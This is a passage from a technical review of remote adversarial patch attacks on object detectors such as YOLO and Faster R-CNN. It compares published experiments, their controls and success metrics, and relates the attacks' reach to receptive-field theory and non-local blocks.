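| 0.001 | 55.4 | 9.21 | 39.6 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 7.23 | 34.7 |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 4.88 | 26.8 |

Clipping the patch to valid pixel values eliminated most of its effect. At the lowest threshold, the unclipped patch removed 83% of the detector's mAP, while the clipped patch removed 29%. Lee and Kolter describe the clipped patch as only marginally better than a random image, but they give no score for the random image.

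The two tests differed in more than clipping. The unclipped patch stayed in the top-left corner at 120 by 120 pixels, while the clipped patch varied in position, size, rotation and brightness. These variations make the task harder, so they account for some of the gap between 9.21% and 39.6%. But Lee and Kolter's own patch lowered mAP much further than DPatch did under the same varied conditions, which suggests that DPatch itself also has a weakness.

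Lee and Kolter found that the detector often recognised the patch with high confidence and went on detecting everything else. They trace this to the false ground truth used to train the patch, which lists the patch as the only object. That object falls within a single grid cell, and the box responsible for that cell dominates the loss, so the loss is already low once the detector recognises the patch. If the detector also reports a pedestrian across the street, the loss may include a penalty for that box's objectness but none for its position or label, because the ground truth has no object there to compare it with.

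This explanation fits YOLO, which assigns objects to cells. Lee and Kolter did not retest Faster R-CNN, so it is unknown whether the fall to 2.90% would occur with valid pixel values.

### Controls for a claim of suppression

To show that a remote patch suppresses detections, an experimenter must first compare it with a plain patch of the same size in the same place. Both patches cover the same pixels and add a foreign square to the scene, so any further loss of detections must come from the computed pattern. Saha and colleagues made this comparison and excluded images in which the patch overlapped an object of the attacked category. The detector's mAP was 76.33% with a white square in the corner and 76.04% without one.

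False alarms on the patch should not count towards the result. Saha and colleagues deleted them before computing average precision (AP), because a patch could otherwise lower the score by looking like many objects. False alarms elsewhere in the image can still lower AP, so it also helps to report the share of real objects missed.

Pixel values have to stay in the valid range throughout the computation. A simple safeguard is to save the patch as an ordinary image file, which cannot store values outside that range, and load it again before the test.

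Results should cover several confidence thresholds because AP doesn't correspond to any one of them. At a threshold of 0.001, a pedestrian whose score has dropped from 0.9 to 0.05 is still detected and contributes to AP. At 0.5, which Lee and Kolter give as the default for real-time detection with YOLOv3, the same pedestrian is no longer detected.

*ARMOR* (2026) evaluates patches that hide cars mainly by the detector's average confidence, which does not show how many cars the detector missed. If nine cars average 0.6 under attack, all nine may score 0.6, and the detector still reports all of them at a threshold of 0.5. Or six may score 0.9 and three may score 0, and the detector misses three.

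Finally, the patch has to work in positions that the attacker did not use to compute it. In *Suppress with a Patch* (2022), Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues computed a patch for the exact centre of the image. Its success rate fell from 95% to about 18% when they moved it by as little as one pixel.

### Success rates

Pavlitskaya and colleagues built the plain-patch comparison into their measure of success:

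$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{a_i}{w_i}\right)$$

N is the number of images, aᵢ is the number of detections in image i with the adversarial patch, and wᵢ is the number with a white patch in the same place.

In an example with three images, the first shows five people, one of whom is covered by the patch. The detector reports four people with the white patch and one with the adversarial patch, which gives 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The covered person does not count as a success for the attacker, because the white patch hides them too. In the second image, the detector reports two objects with either patch, which gives 0. In the third, it reports five with the white patch and six with the adversarial one. This would give −0.2, but the formula replaces negative values with 0. The success rate is the average of the three values, 0.75/3, or 25%.

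Replacing negative values with 0 biases the success rate upwards. Suppose a useless patch changes the number of detections from four to three in one image and from four to five in another. The total has not changed, but the success rate is 12.5%.

The formula also counts boxes without checking what they contain. If the detector loses two pedestrians and reports two false objects on the patch, the count stays the same and the attack scores 0. Relabelling a pedestrian also leaves the count unchanged. *Fluently Lying* (2026) measures this kind of mismatch by subtracting the percentage of detections lost from the percentage of mAP lost. Detections and mAP usually fall together in conventional detectors, but the paper reports a case in which the two losses differed by 63 points.

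Success rates from different studies are rarely comparable. Suppose a patch hides nine of ten pedestrians who stand well apart. Pavlitskaya and colleagues would score the image 0.9, and Cao and colleagues would count it as a full success because one hidden pedestrian is enough. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) cites a definition that requires every box in the image to disappear, so the attack would fail.

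A more direct measure would match boxes to objects before counting. An object counts as found if a box has the right label and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object. The experimenter lists the objects that the detector finds with the white patch in place and reports the share of them that it misses with the adversarial patch. False alarms cannot affect this figure. Objects that still have a box under another label can go in a separate column.

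## Experiments that erase distant objects

Three groups ran the main digital tests of remote patches between 2019 and 2022. They attacked YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, convolutional detectors from 2016 and 2018 that newer versions have replaced. The groups had different aims, patch positions and measures of success, so their figures are not directly comparable.

| | Lee and Kolter | Saha and colleagues | Pavlitskaya and colleagues |
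|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | YOLOv3 | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
| Photographs | COCO | Pascal VOC, KITTI | COCO |
| Objects to hide | all | one category | all |
| Side of the patch, in a 416-pixel image | 80 to 120 pixels | 100 pixels | 100 pixels |
| Position | anywhere | top-left corner | centre or anywhere |
| Can the patch cover a target? | yes | no | yes |
| Comparison | no patch | no patch, white, noise | white patch |
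| Measure | mAP | AP of the attacked category | share of detections lost |

### Erasing everything in the picture

Lee and Kolter wanted a single patch that would make YOLOv3 miss every object in any photograph, wherever it was placed. They ran 300,000 updates from each of five random starting patterns and kept the best result. They pasted this patch at random positions into COCO's validation photographs, where it covered 3.7% to 8.3% of the image. For comparison with DPatch, they also computed an unclipped version fixed in the top-left corner. The table gives mAP.

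| Confidence threshold | No patch | Patch with valid pixels, random positions | Unclipped patch, fixed corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 13.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 10.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 7.2 | 0.05 |

With its pixel values clipped to the valid range, the patch removed 75% of the detector's mAP at the lowest threshold and 82% at a threshold of 0.5. Without clipping, the patch removed nearly all of the mAP within 5,000 updates, but it could not be printed because some of its pixel values were invalid.

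The training objective explains much of the advantage over DPatch. Lee and Kolter kept the true labels instead of using false labels that list only the patch, as DPatch does. Every grid cell that an object's box overlaps therefore contributes to the loss, which rises most when the detector misses all the objects. This gives the gradient information about every object in the training photographs.

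The baseline images had no patch, so some of the fall in mAP comes from the patch covering objects. The clipped DPatch gives an upper limit for this part. It was applied at the same random positions and sizes, so it covered about as many objects, and it left an mAP of 39.6 at the lowest threshold. Unless the DPatch pattern helped the detector, covering objects accounts for at most about 16 of the 42 points that the stronger patch removed, and at least about 26 must come from the stronger patch's pattern.

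The finished patch has stripes like a zebra's, although the objective does not refer to zebras. Lee and Kolter take the stripes to be a pattern that the detector responds to especially strongly. Zebra also had the lowest AP of any category under attack at the 0.001 threshold, at 1.27%. This may be because Lee and Kolter did not remove false alarms on the patch before scoring. Few photographs contain zebras, so if the detector confidently reported a zebra on the patch in most images, these false detections would far outnumber the real zebras. However, they cannot lower the AP of the other 79 categories.

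They also plotted the scores of candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression for example photographs. The high scores cluster on the objects in the clean photographs, but most of them cluster on the patch when it is present.

The patch in these plots must be lowering the scores of distant objects through features that all the boxes share, and the high scores on the patch are a separate effect of the same pattern. YOLOv3 gives each candidate box its own objectness score, and the boxes do not compete for a fixed total, so a high score on the patch does not by itself lower a pedestrian's score. Non-maximum suppression cannot connect the two either, because a box on the patch removes only boxes that overlap it.

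Some common categories were still detected better than the rest. AP was highest for people (23.06%) at a threshold of 0.5 and for cars (30% to 35%) at the lower thresholds. These figures average over all patch positions, so they do not show whether the people still detected were far from the patch or just easy to recognise.

### Erasing one category

Saha and colleagues designed their experiment so that the patch could not cover its targets. Each patch targeted one of Pascal VOC's 20 categories and had a fixed position near the top-left corner of the image. For each category, they kept only photographs in which no object of that category overlapped the 100-pixel patch. This left 136 of the 205 photographs with aeroplanes, for example, and 1,286 of the 2,097 with people.

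The attack lowers the probability that YOLOv2 assigns to the chosen category in every cell responsible for an object of that category, while keeping the pixels in the valid range. In the per-image version, Saha and colleagues computed a new patch for each photograph, with at most 250 updates. For the universal version, they split each category's photographs in half, computed one patch on the first half and tested it on the second.

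The per-image patches lowered mean AP from 76.04% to 55.42%, and the universal patches lowered it from 76.85% to 56.24%. The clean figures differ because the universal test used only half the photographs. A square of random noise (76.20%) and an "out-of-context" patch (75.93%) in the same corner barely changed mean AP. These controls and the white square rule out the explanation that any foreign object in the corner disturbs the detector.

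The averages conceal a wide spread. The table gives AP for nine of the twenty categories.

| Category | Clean | With universal patch | Points lost to universal patch | Points lost to per-image patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 79.25 | 29.66 | 49.6 | 34.2 |
| Train | 87.59 | 42.07 | 45.5 | 35.3 |
| Bird | 77.19 | 39.70 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| Cat | 80.59 | 44.41 | 36.2 | 23.7 |
| Television | 76.56 | 47.96 | 28.6 | 26.6 |
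| Car | 79.47 | 60.26 | 19.2 | 17.6 |
| Person | 75.41 | 65.20 | 10.2 | 15.8 |
| Sofa | 76.96 | 72.04 | 4.9 | 15.7 |
| Dining table | 77.39 | 77.12 | 0.3 | 5.1 |

The universal patch cut the AP for aeroplanes by more than half but had almost no effect on dining tables. Patches computed separately for each photograph also had little effect on dining tables, so the universal patch did not fail only because one pattern had to work in many different dining rooms. Per-image patches worked fairly well against sofas, although the universal patch did not.

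Object size does not seem to explain why some categories resist a corner patch. Trains are large, so more of the evidence for them lies far from the patch, but their detection fell almost as much as that of aeroplanes. Aeroplanes and birds often appear against plain sky, where a patch is the only other structure in view. That might explain why they are vulnerable, but not why cats are. Saha and colleagues did not test what separates the vulnerable categories from the resistant ones. Some categories also had few test photographs (68 with aeroplanes and 74 with trains), so differences of a few points mean little.

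The universal patch did more damage than the per-image patches in the first six categories of the table, even though a patch made for one photograph has an easier task. This is probably because the universal patches were trained for longer. The aeroplane patch received ten updates on each of 68 photographs, repeated 100 times, for a total of 68,000 updates, while a per-image patch received at most 250. The per-image results therefore understate how much damage a corner patch can do to a single photograph.

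Saha and colleagues also tried the universal attack on KITTI, a set of photographs taken from a moving car. They used the same YOLOv2 model, trained on Pascal VOC, and cropped a square from the middle of each frame. The patch was again in the top-left corner, where it almost never overlapped cars or pedestrians because they are on the ground. AP fell from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people.

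These losses are proportionally about twice as large as those on Pascal VOC, probably because the detector had not been trained on road scenes and was already less sure of its detections, as its lower scores on clean images suggest. A driving system would normally use a detector trained on road scenes, so the KITTI figures may exaggerate the effect on a real system.

### Hidden or relabelled

Saha and colleagues call their attack a blindness attack, but it targets only the category scores. An object may then vanish or get another label, depending on where the lost probability goes.

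In YOLOv2, the category probabilities for a box add up to 1. With 20 categories, the largest of them is always at least 1/20, or 0.05. Suppose a box on an aeroplane keeps an objectness of 0.9 while the patch pushes its "aeroplane" probability from 0.95 to nearly zero. The box's best score is then at least

$$0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{20} = 0.045$$

which is nine times the threshold of 0.005 that Saha and colleagues used. At that threshold the box cannot disappear and only its label changes. At a practical threshold of 0.5, the result depends on how the probability spreads. If "bird" receives 0.6 of it, the score is 0.54 and the detector reports a bird. If no category receives more than 0.55, the score stays below 0.5 and the aeroplane vanishes from the output.

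This calculation assumes that objectness stays the same, but the patch may lower it as a side effect, since both scores come from the same features. Saha and colleagues scored only the attacked category, so their AP figures do not distinguish between aeroplanes the detector missed and those it labelled as birds. For the same reason, they give no figures for their claim that the patch does not affect other categories.

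In the objectness attack, Saha and colleagues computed a patch for each photograph to push objectness below 0.005. A box's final score can never exceed its objectness, so a successful attack removes a box whatever its label. Mean AP fell from 76.04% to 58.49%, almost as far as with the category attack, although each patch took up to 2,000 updates instead of 250. A patch in the corner can therefore suppress detections in the strict sense.

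Aeroplanes, boats and people lost slightly more AP to the objectness attack than to the category attack. Cats, however, lost only 9 points to the objectness attack, compared with 24 to the category attack, and dogs lost 13 compared with 22. This may be because the category attack partly worked by relabelling cats as dogs and dogs as cats, which is easier than hiding the animal. But the difference between the attacks was small for cows and sheep.

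The other experiment tested relabelling directly. For each category, Saha and colleagues took 500 photographs containing no objects of that kind and computed patches to make the detector give every object that label. They then scored the output as though the false label were correct. AP rose from zero to an average of 18.61%, ranging from 12% for "bottle" to 29% for "person". A patch in the corner can therefore relabel objects, but these results suggest that this is harder than making the correct label disappear.

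Pavlitskaya and colleagues used the average objectness of the candidate boxes on all three of YOLOv3's grids as their loss, and adjusted the patch to reduce it. Computing this loss does not require a list of the objects in each photograph. They chose it after preliminary tests in which objectness affected the attack's success more than box position or category did.

### Where the patch is

An attack can fail for two easily confused reasons: the patch is not exactly at the position the attacker computed, or it is too far from the object.

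Pavlitskaya and colleagues studied how the attack depends on the patch's exact position. They computed patches on 10,000 COCO photographs and tested them on 5,000 others at a threshold of 0.5. Shifting their centre patch by one pixel cut its success rate from 95% to about 18%.

The way the network downsamples the image is a likely explanation. YOLOv3 halves the resolution five times to reach its coarsest grid, which has one cell for every 32 pixels. At each halving, it computes values at only every second position. Moving the patch by one pixel changes which of its pixels line up with those positions. A patch that has only ever occupied one place can depend on that exact alignment.

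Random placement during the computation prevents this. Patches computed at random positions reached a success rate of 72.1%, and 73.5% when the position also varied between the photographs used for a single update. A third method, which gradually expanded the area where the patch could land outwards from the centre, reached 68.3% to 69.2%. Repeating the same computation with different random numbers changed the success rate by up to 3.75 points, so only the fixed patch's failure is clearly not due to chance. Random placement took 36 hours of computation, compared with 31 without it.

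These results raise doubt about whether the universal patches of Saha and colleagues, who computed and tested them in the same corner position, would work if shifted by a few pixels. An attacker placing a patch in the street could not avoid an error of that size. Their experiment still shows that pixels in the corner can change a detection elsewhere in the image.

The three main studies hardly measured how a patch's effect changes with its distance from the object. A success rate of 72% over random positions could mean that a patch hides 72% of objects at every distance, or equally that it hides nearly all objects close to it and very few farther away. Many photographers place their subject near the middle of the image, so a randomly placed patch is often not far from it.

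Two smaller studies point towards the second possibility. In *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples*, McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser (2020) computed patches to hide people from YOLOv3 at random positions in the image. The detector's average confidence in the person was 0.80 higher with the patch along the edges of the image than with it in the interior. Without any patch, average confidence was about 0.90 on their training photographs, so a patch at the edge had almost no effect. They then restricted the patch to positions within 25 pixels of the person, and in the one photograph they mapped in detail, confidence fell to zero at the great majority of those positions.

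McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser suggest that a patch can affect a person only if it touches a grid cell the person occupies. That cannot be true in general, because the KITTI patches in the sky hid cars on the road. They also used only 32 photographs to compute the patch and three to test it, but the contrast between edge and interior is too large to dismiss.

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, used Lee and Kolter's method to recompute the YOLOv3 patch. They pasted it at many positions in a photograph of household objects and recorded how confidently the detector identified a tennis racket each time. The patch stopped suppressing the detection when its edge was about 400 pixels from the racket's bounding box. Their camera recorded images 1,280 pixels wide, and the patch was normally a quarter of the image's width. If those dimensions applied here, that distance was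 about 1.25 patch widths.

A test with one racket in one room cannot establish a general range, and Schack and colleagues note that the radius depends on the sizes of the patch, the object and the image. The test does show that Lee and Kolter's description of their patch's reach, "anywhere in the image", is too strong for at least one object. Schack and colleagues found the racket hard to hide and suggest that this is because rackets are rare in COCO. Lee and Kolter's results are evidence against that explanation, since people are the most common category in COCO and kept the highest AP at a threshold of 0.5.

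A distant patch may fail to suppress the detection of small objects for another reason. *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling* (2024) explains that only a small area of the image affects the detector's result for a small face, so a distant patch has little effect. The paper proposes repeating the patch in a grid, so that any crop of the image contains part of a patch and no face is far from one.

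### How large the patch is

Larger patches hide more objects in every study that varied patch size. Saha and colleagues give the clearest figures, because their patches never covered the targets. The table shows mean AP on YOLOv2.

| Side of the patch | Share of the image | Per-image patches | Universal patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0% | 76.04 | 76.85 |
| 50 pixels | 1.4% | 73.77 | 76.47 |
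| 75 pixels | 3.3% | 66.79 | 72.25 |
| 100 pixels | 5.8% | 55.42 | 56.24 |

The effect of a patch grows faster than its area. Enlarging a universal patch from 75 to 100 pixels increases its area by 78%, but the loss it causes rises from 4.6 points to 20.6. A universal patch of 50 pixels has almost no effect, even though per-image patches of that size cause a loss of 2 points. The drop between 75 and 100 pixels is largest for trains, whose AP falls from 85.04% to 42.07% with universal patches. For people, a 75-pixel universal patch has no visible effect.

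Part of this growth may be due to distance. Saha and colleagues kept the patch's top-left corner in the same place, so a larger patch also reached further into the picture and closer to the objects. To separate size from distance, an experimenter would have to fix the edge nearest the objects and enlarge the patch away from them.

In the studies on YOLOv3, patches become effective at roughly the same size. Pavlitskaya and colleagues could not exceed a success rate of 50% with patches smaller than 60 pixels, passed 90% at 100 pixels and gained little from larger patches. They tested this on only eight photographs under ideal conditions, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. In the three test photographs of McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser, the detector's average confidence in the person was 0.88 with a 50-pixel patch, 0.63 at 70 pixels, 0.30 at 100 pixels and 0.23 at 150 pixels.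 A 100-pixel square of random noise left the confidence at 0.99.

These sizes are large for a patch that is supposed to be elsewhere in the scene. A square that covers 5.8% of the image has sides about a quarter as long as the image's. A pedestrian across the road often takes up far less of a street photograph.

### Detectors released since 2023

Researchers have hardly tested remote patches on current detectors. They have attacked YOLOv8 (2023) and later versions many times, but nearly always with the patch on the object. No published experiment appears to repeat the corner test on these detectors with the controls Saha and colleagues used.

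Experiments usually place the patch inside the object's box. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024), whose tests include YOLOv8, centres the patch in each person's box and makes its side three quarters as long as the box's shorter side. Because a patch this large hides so much of the person, a grey square in the same place serves as the control. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) also centres the patch in the box, for attacks on YOLOv10. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), which tests YOLOv9 among others, puts the patches on the people themselves, as do Cao and colleagues, who extended their tests to YOLOv8, YOLO11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR2.

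A method that searches for the best patch position could in principle discover remote attacks by itself. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes one that chooses the position, pattern and size of a patch using only the detector's output. The paper tests it on YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and the transformer detector YOLOS. In one setting it suppressed the detector's original top category in 77.5% of images, with a median of 49 queries and a patch covering 8.3% of the image. But the search may place the patch on the object, and it uses closeness to the nearest object and overlap with it as guides, so a high success rate is not evidence that the patch works from a distance.

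*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) tests a DPatch-type attack on YOLO11. Confidence in a cup fell by 100%, and confidence in a potted plant fell by at most 33% when the patch was both computed and tested digitally. Liu and colleagues designed DPatch for a corner of the image, but the 2025 paper reports these scores by object, not by distance from the patch, so they don't show whether the attack suppresses detection of distant objects.

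Recent work on patches placed off the object often still uses the old YOLOv3 detector. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked it with strips on the ground around three sides of a car, the arrangement Du and colleagues used in 2021. The strips lowered objectness by 85.5% in the digital test, but they surrounded the car rather than being placed at a distance from it.

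According to Schack and colleagues, the patches they used do not transfer to detectors other than the one they were computed for. A patch made for YOLOv3 could therefore fail on YOLO11 even if YOLO11 is vulnerable to a different patch. A fair test of new detectors requires computing a new patch for each, rather than reusing the published patches.

Researchers have tested patch position much more thoroughly on image classifiers than on detectors. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) pasted ten existing patches, in three sizes, at every second pixel position across 50,000 photographs. A similar test of a current detector would also have to record the distance from the patch to each object, and whether the detector still found that object when a plain patch replaced the adversarial one.

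## How far one part of the image influences a detection elsewhere

A patch in the corner of an image can hide a pedestrian in the middle only if the detector uses pixels from the corner to compute the scores of the pedestrian's bounding boxes. YOLO and Faster R-CNN both do this, at least to a small degree. The influence of those pixels depends on the layers between the image and the boxes, and some detectors have layers that pass information directly from one side of the image to the other.

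### The theoretical receptive field

The theoretical receptive field of an output is the set of all input pixels that could affect it. Pixels outside this region have no effect on the output, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) note in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. A patch outside the receptive fields of all the boxes around a pedestrian therefore cannot change the scores of those boxes, whatever its colours.

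In a convolutional network, the width of the field follows from the sizes of the filters:

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,j_{l-1} \qquad\qquad j_l = j_{l-1}\,s_l$$

Here r is the width of the receptive field after layer l, in input pixels, and k is the width of that layer's filter. The stride s is the number of positions the filter moves between one output and the next. The spacing j is the distance, in input pixels, between neighbouring positions in the layer. Both r and j start at 1. A filter 1 position wide does not widen the field. A filter 3 positions wide adds one position on each side, and each position corresponds to more input pixels every time the network halves the resolution.

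YOLOv3 starts with a layer of 3×3 filters, followed by five stages. Each stage begins with a 3×3 layer of stride 2, which halves the resolution, and then repeats a block of one 1×1 layer and one 3×3 layer. These stages form the backbone, which computes the features. The head, which turns the features into boxes, has three more 3×3 layers on the path to the coarsest grid.

| Part of YOLOv3 | Blocks | Spacing (pixels) | Added to the field (pixels) | Width of the field (pixels) |
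|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Stage 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 + 4 | 9 |
| Stage 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 + 16 | 29 |
| Stage 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 + 128 | 165 |
| Stage 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 + 256 | 437 |
| Stage 5 | 4 | 32 | 32 + 256 | 725 |
| Head | – | 32 | 192 | 917 |

In stage 5, for example, the layer that halves the resolution adds 2 × 16 = 32 pixels, and each of the four blocks adds 2 × 32 = 64.

After the backbone, the receptive field is 725 pixels wide, more than the image's 416. But the field is centred on its own cell, so a cell at the left edge reaches only about 362 pixels to the right and misses the far side of the image. The head extends this reach to 458 pixels, so every cell of the coarsest grid can in theory respond to a patch anywhere in the image, even in a corner.

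The terms are not standard. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses "effective receptive field" for the area that can possibly influence an output, which this report calls the theoretical field.

### The effective receptive field

The effective receptive field is the part of the receptive field whose pixels affect an output appreciably. Luo and colleagues measure a pixel's influence by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, which is how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. This derivative depends on the image, so they average it over many inputs.

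Influence is greatest at the centre of the field because central pixels have more routes to the output. Take a single row of pixels and four layers of filters, each 3 positions wide with all its weights equal to 1. The output depends on nine pixels, and the number of routes from each pixel to the output is

$$1,\; 4,\; 10,\; 16,\; 19,\; 16,\; 10,\; 4,\; 1$$

In two dimensions the numbers for rows and columns multiply, so the central pixel has 361 routes and a corner pixel has one.

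With more layers, these numbers approach a Gaussian (bell) curve, for the same reason that the total of many dice does. For n layers of filters of width k with equal weights, the standard deviation of the curve is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

The theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, n, but σ grows only with the square root of n. Four layers of 3-wide filters have a theoretical field of 9 pixels and a σ of 1.6. A hundred layers have a field of 201 pixels and a σ of 8.2. The region within two standard deviations of the center, which holds about 95% of the influence, therefore makes up 73% of the theoretical field with four layers but only 16% with a hundred.

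Luo and colleagues extend the result to random weights and, with some simplifying assumptions, to networks with the usual non-linear steps between layers. They also find that halving the resolution widens the effective field and that skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, narrow it. YOLOv3 and the usual backbones of Faster R-CNN halve the resolution and use skip connections.

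Training widens the effective field too. In a network that labels the pixels of street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. The effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards, still less than a third of the theoretical width.

A corner patch made YOLOv2 lose half its average precision for aeroplanes. If influence followed a Gaussian curve exactly, remote patches would have almost no effect. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues count a pixel as part of the effective field if its influence is more than about 4.6% of the central pixel's. A Gaussian curve that has dropped to 4.6% of its peak at some distance drops to about four millionths of its peak at twice that distance.

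The derivative describes the effect of a small change to one pixel. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 colour values, and the attacker can change them all by large amounts, choosing each so that its effect adds to the others. The Gaussian result describes the bulk of the influence and allows for deviations at individual points, so the few routes from a distant pixel may have more influence in a trained network than the Gaussian curve predicts.

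The effective field thus indicates roughly how an attack weakens with distance, but not the distance beyond which a patch has no effect. It is consistent with McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser's finding that patches along the edge of the image barely affected YOLOv3, and with the limited range that Schack and colleagues measured around a tennis racket. It also suggests that small patches in the corner fail because they have fewer pixels whose weak effects can add up.

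### Narrowing the field of YOLOv2

Saha and colleagues tested the role of the receptive field by replacing all the filters in the later layers of YOLOv2 with 1×1 filters, which do not combine neighbouring positions. By the recursion above, this narrows the theoretical field from about 570 pixels to about 180. They then repeated the corner attack with universal patches. The table gives average precision.

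| Category | Normal YOLOv2, no patch | 1×1 filters, no patch | 1×1 filters, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 20 categories | 76.85 | 59.55 | 59.57 |
| Aeroplane | 79.25 | 69.34 | 69.25 |
| Car | 79.47 | 73.98 | 74.12 |
| Cat | 80.59 | 51.71 | 52.09 |
| Sofa | 76.96 | 43.04 | 42.95 |
| Train | 87.59 | 54.52 | 54.54 |

The attack, which had lowered the normal detector's performance by more than 20 points, no longer had any effect. For most of the image, this was guaranteed. A field 180 pixels wide extends only 90 pixels from its centre, so a cell further than that from the patch receives nothing from it. If the original drop had come from the way detections were scored or from duplicate removal, narrowing the field would probably not have eliminated it completely, so the experiment also counts against those explanations.

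The change lowered accuracy on clean images by 17 points. Accuracy fell by more than 30 points each for trains and sofas, but by fewer than 6 for cars. A receptive field of 180 pixels cannot cover a train that spans a 416-pixel image, so the modified detector has to recognise the train from parts of it. A 1×1 filter also has a ninth as many weights as a 3×3 filter, so the network has less capacity to learn. Saha and colleagues give both problems as reasons not to use this change as a defence. Because of these problems, the 17-point drop also does not measure how much the scene around an object helps the detector.

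### Adding a direct connection between distant positions

Huang, Wang and colleagues, whose group had published the signboard attack on stop signs a year earlier, ran the opposite experiment in *New Threats against Object Detector with Non-local Block* (2020), widening the effective field to see whether the attack improved. They trained Faster R-CNN twice on COCO, once as usual and once with a non-local block inserted in its backbone.

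A non-local block gives each position a weighted sum of the features at all positions, however far apart they are:

$$z_k = W_z\,y_k + x_k \qquad\qquad y_k = \frac{1}{C}\sum_m f(x_k, x_m)\,g(x_m)$$

Here x_k is the feature vector at position k and z_k is the block's output there. The function f measures how well positions k and m match, g transforms the features before they are added, W_z is a learned matrix, and C scales the weights. The block adds the sum to the original features, so the output keeps the local information. Engineers use such blocks to capture relationships between distant parts of an image.

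Huang and colleagues computed a separate universal patch for each detector, using 721 frames from five videos filmed from cars. They optimised each patch to lower the "stop sign" probability in every region that the detector considered. They scaled the patch to 1.5 times the sign's width and height and pasted it 1.5 sign heights below the sign. The gap between sign and patch was 1.5 sign heights if they measured that distance between edges, but only a quarter of a sign height if they measured it between centres.

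The patches were tested on 4,073 frames from 36 other videos. An attack counted as successful if the detector missed at least one stop sign it had previously detected. Other patches were computed to make the detector report a boat elsewhere in a scene that contained no boats.

| | With non-local block | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs detected, no patch | 80.6% | 78.6% |
| Patch hides a stop sign | 52.7% | 7.6% |
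| False boat entirely clear of the patch | 53.5% | 0% |
| False boat with less than 40% of its box on the patch | 55.4% | 6.6% |

The two detectors found stop signs about equally well, but the patch hid a sign seven times as often when the detector had the block. The detector without the block falsely reported boats only on or around the patch, whereas the one with the block reported them elsewhere in more than half the frames.

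The experiment did not include a plain square patch for comparison. Such a patch might hide some signs by changing the scene below them, but it would have to disturb one detector far more than the other to explain the gap between 52.7% and 7.6%. The detectors had the same design and training data, apart from the block.

### The map of patch positions

These tests kept the patch directly below the sign. To find out where else it worked, Huang and colleagues divided each image into cells 1.5 times as wide and as tall as the stop sign, and pasted the patch into one cell at a time across an 11 by 11 grid around the sign. They reused the patches computed for the position below it. The outermost patches are centred about 7.5 sign heights or widths away, which leaves a gap of about 6.25 between patch and sign. Of 831 frames, they kept the 670 in which the detector with the block found a stop sign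 and the 645 in which the ordinary detector did.

With the non-local block, the patch hid the sign in more than 10% of cases at every position on the map, and the rate was above 30% in most positions. It was highest close to the sign, roughly constant further out and somewhat lower along the top, bottom and right edges. Without the block, the rate was very low except in a small, roughly circular area around the sign.

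This is the clearest measurement of distance in the experiments so far, and it meets the definition of a remote patch by a wide margin. But the distant positions come from a different set of images than the near ones. In a frame 1,080 pixels tall, the outermost patch fits below a sign at mid-height only if the sign is at most about 65 pixels tall. The edges of the map therefore reflect small signs, which may be easier to hide, so the effect could look more constant with distance than it is. The ordinary detector was tested on the same selection of images and still resisted the patch, so the contrast between the two maps holds.

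The team also attacked 24 categories from the Open Images dataset with the detector that had the non-local block. They placed each patch one object height (or width) from a chosen object and excluded images without enough room to keep it away from the others. Each patch was 1.5 times the average size of the target objects. The attack succeeded in 69.9% of cases on average, with a wide range between categories:

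| Category | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Dog | 99.3% |
| Train | 97.0% |
| Cat | 96.4% |
| Person | 71.2% |
| Car | 53.4% |
| Wine glass | 37.3% |
| Tie | 31.6% |
| Clock | 18.6% |

The high average shows that stop signs are not unusually vulnerable. The team did not run this test on the ordinary detector, so it's unclear how much the non-local block contributed to the result. Images in Open Images also often contain many target objects, which makes them easier to attack if losing any one of them counts as a success, as it did for stop signs.

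### Why the influence does not fade with distance

Huang and colleagues explain the flat part of the map with a derivation for a simplified non-local block. Each position has a single number x instead of a vector of features, and the match between two positions is the product of their numbers. With N positions and a learned weight W_g, the weighted sum at position i becomes

$$y_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j x_i\,x_j\,W_g\,x_j = \frac{W_g}{N}\,x_i\sum_j x_j^2$$

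Its derivative with respect to the feature at position m is

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_m} = \frac{W_g}{N}\times\begin{cases}\displaystyle\sum_{j\neq i}x_j^2 + 3x_i^2 & \text{if } m = i\\[2ex] 2\,x_i\,x_m & \text{if } m\neq i\end{cases}$$

The expression for the influence of another position, 2x_i x_m, does not depend on distance, so a feature at the far side of the picture has the same influence as an equally strong one a few positions away.

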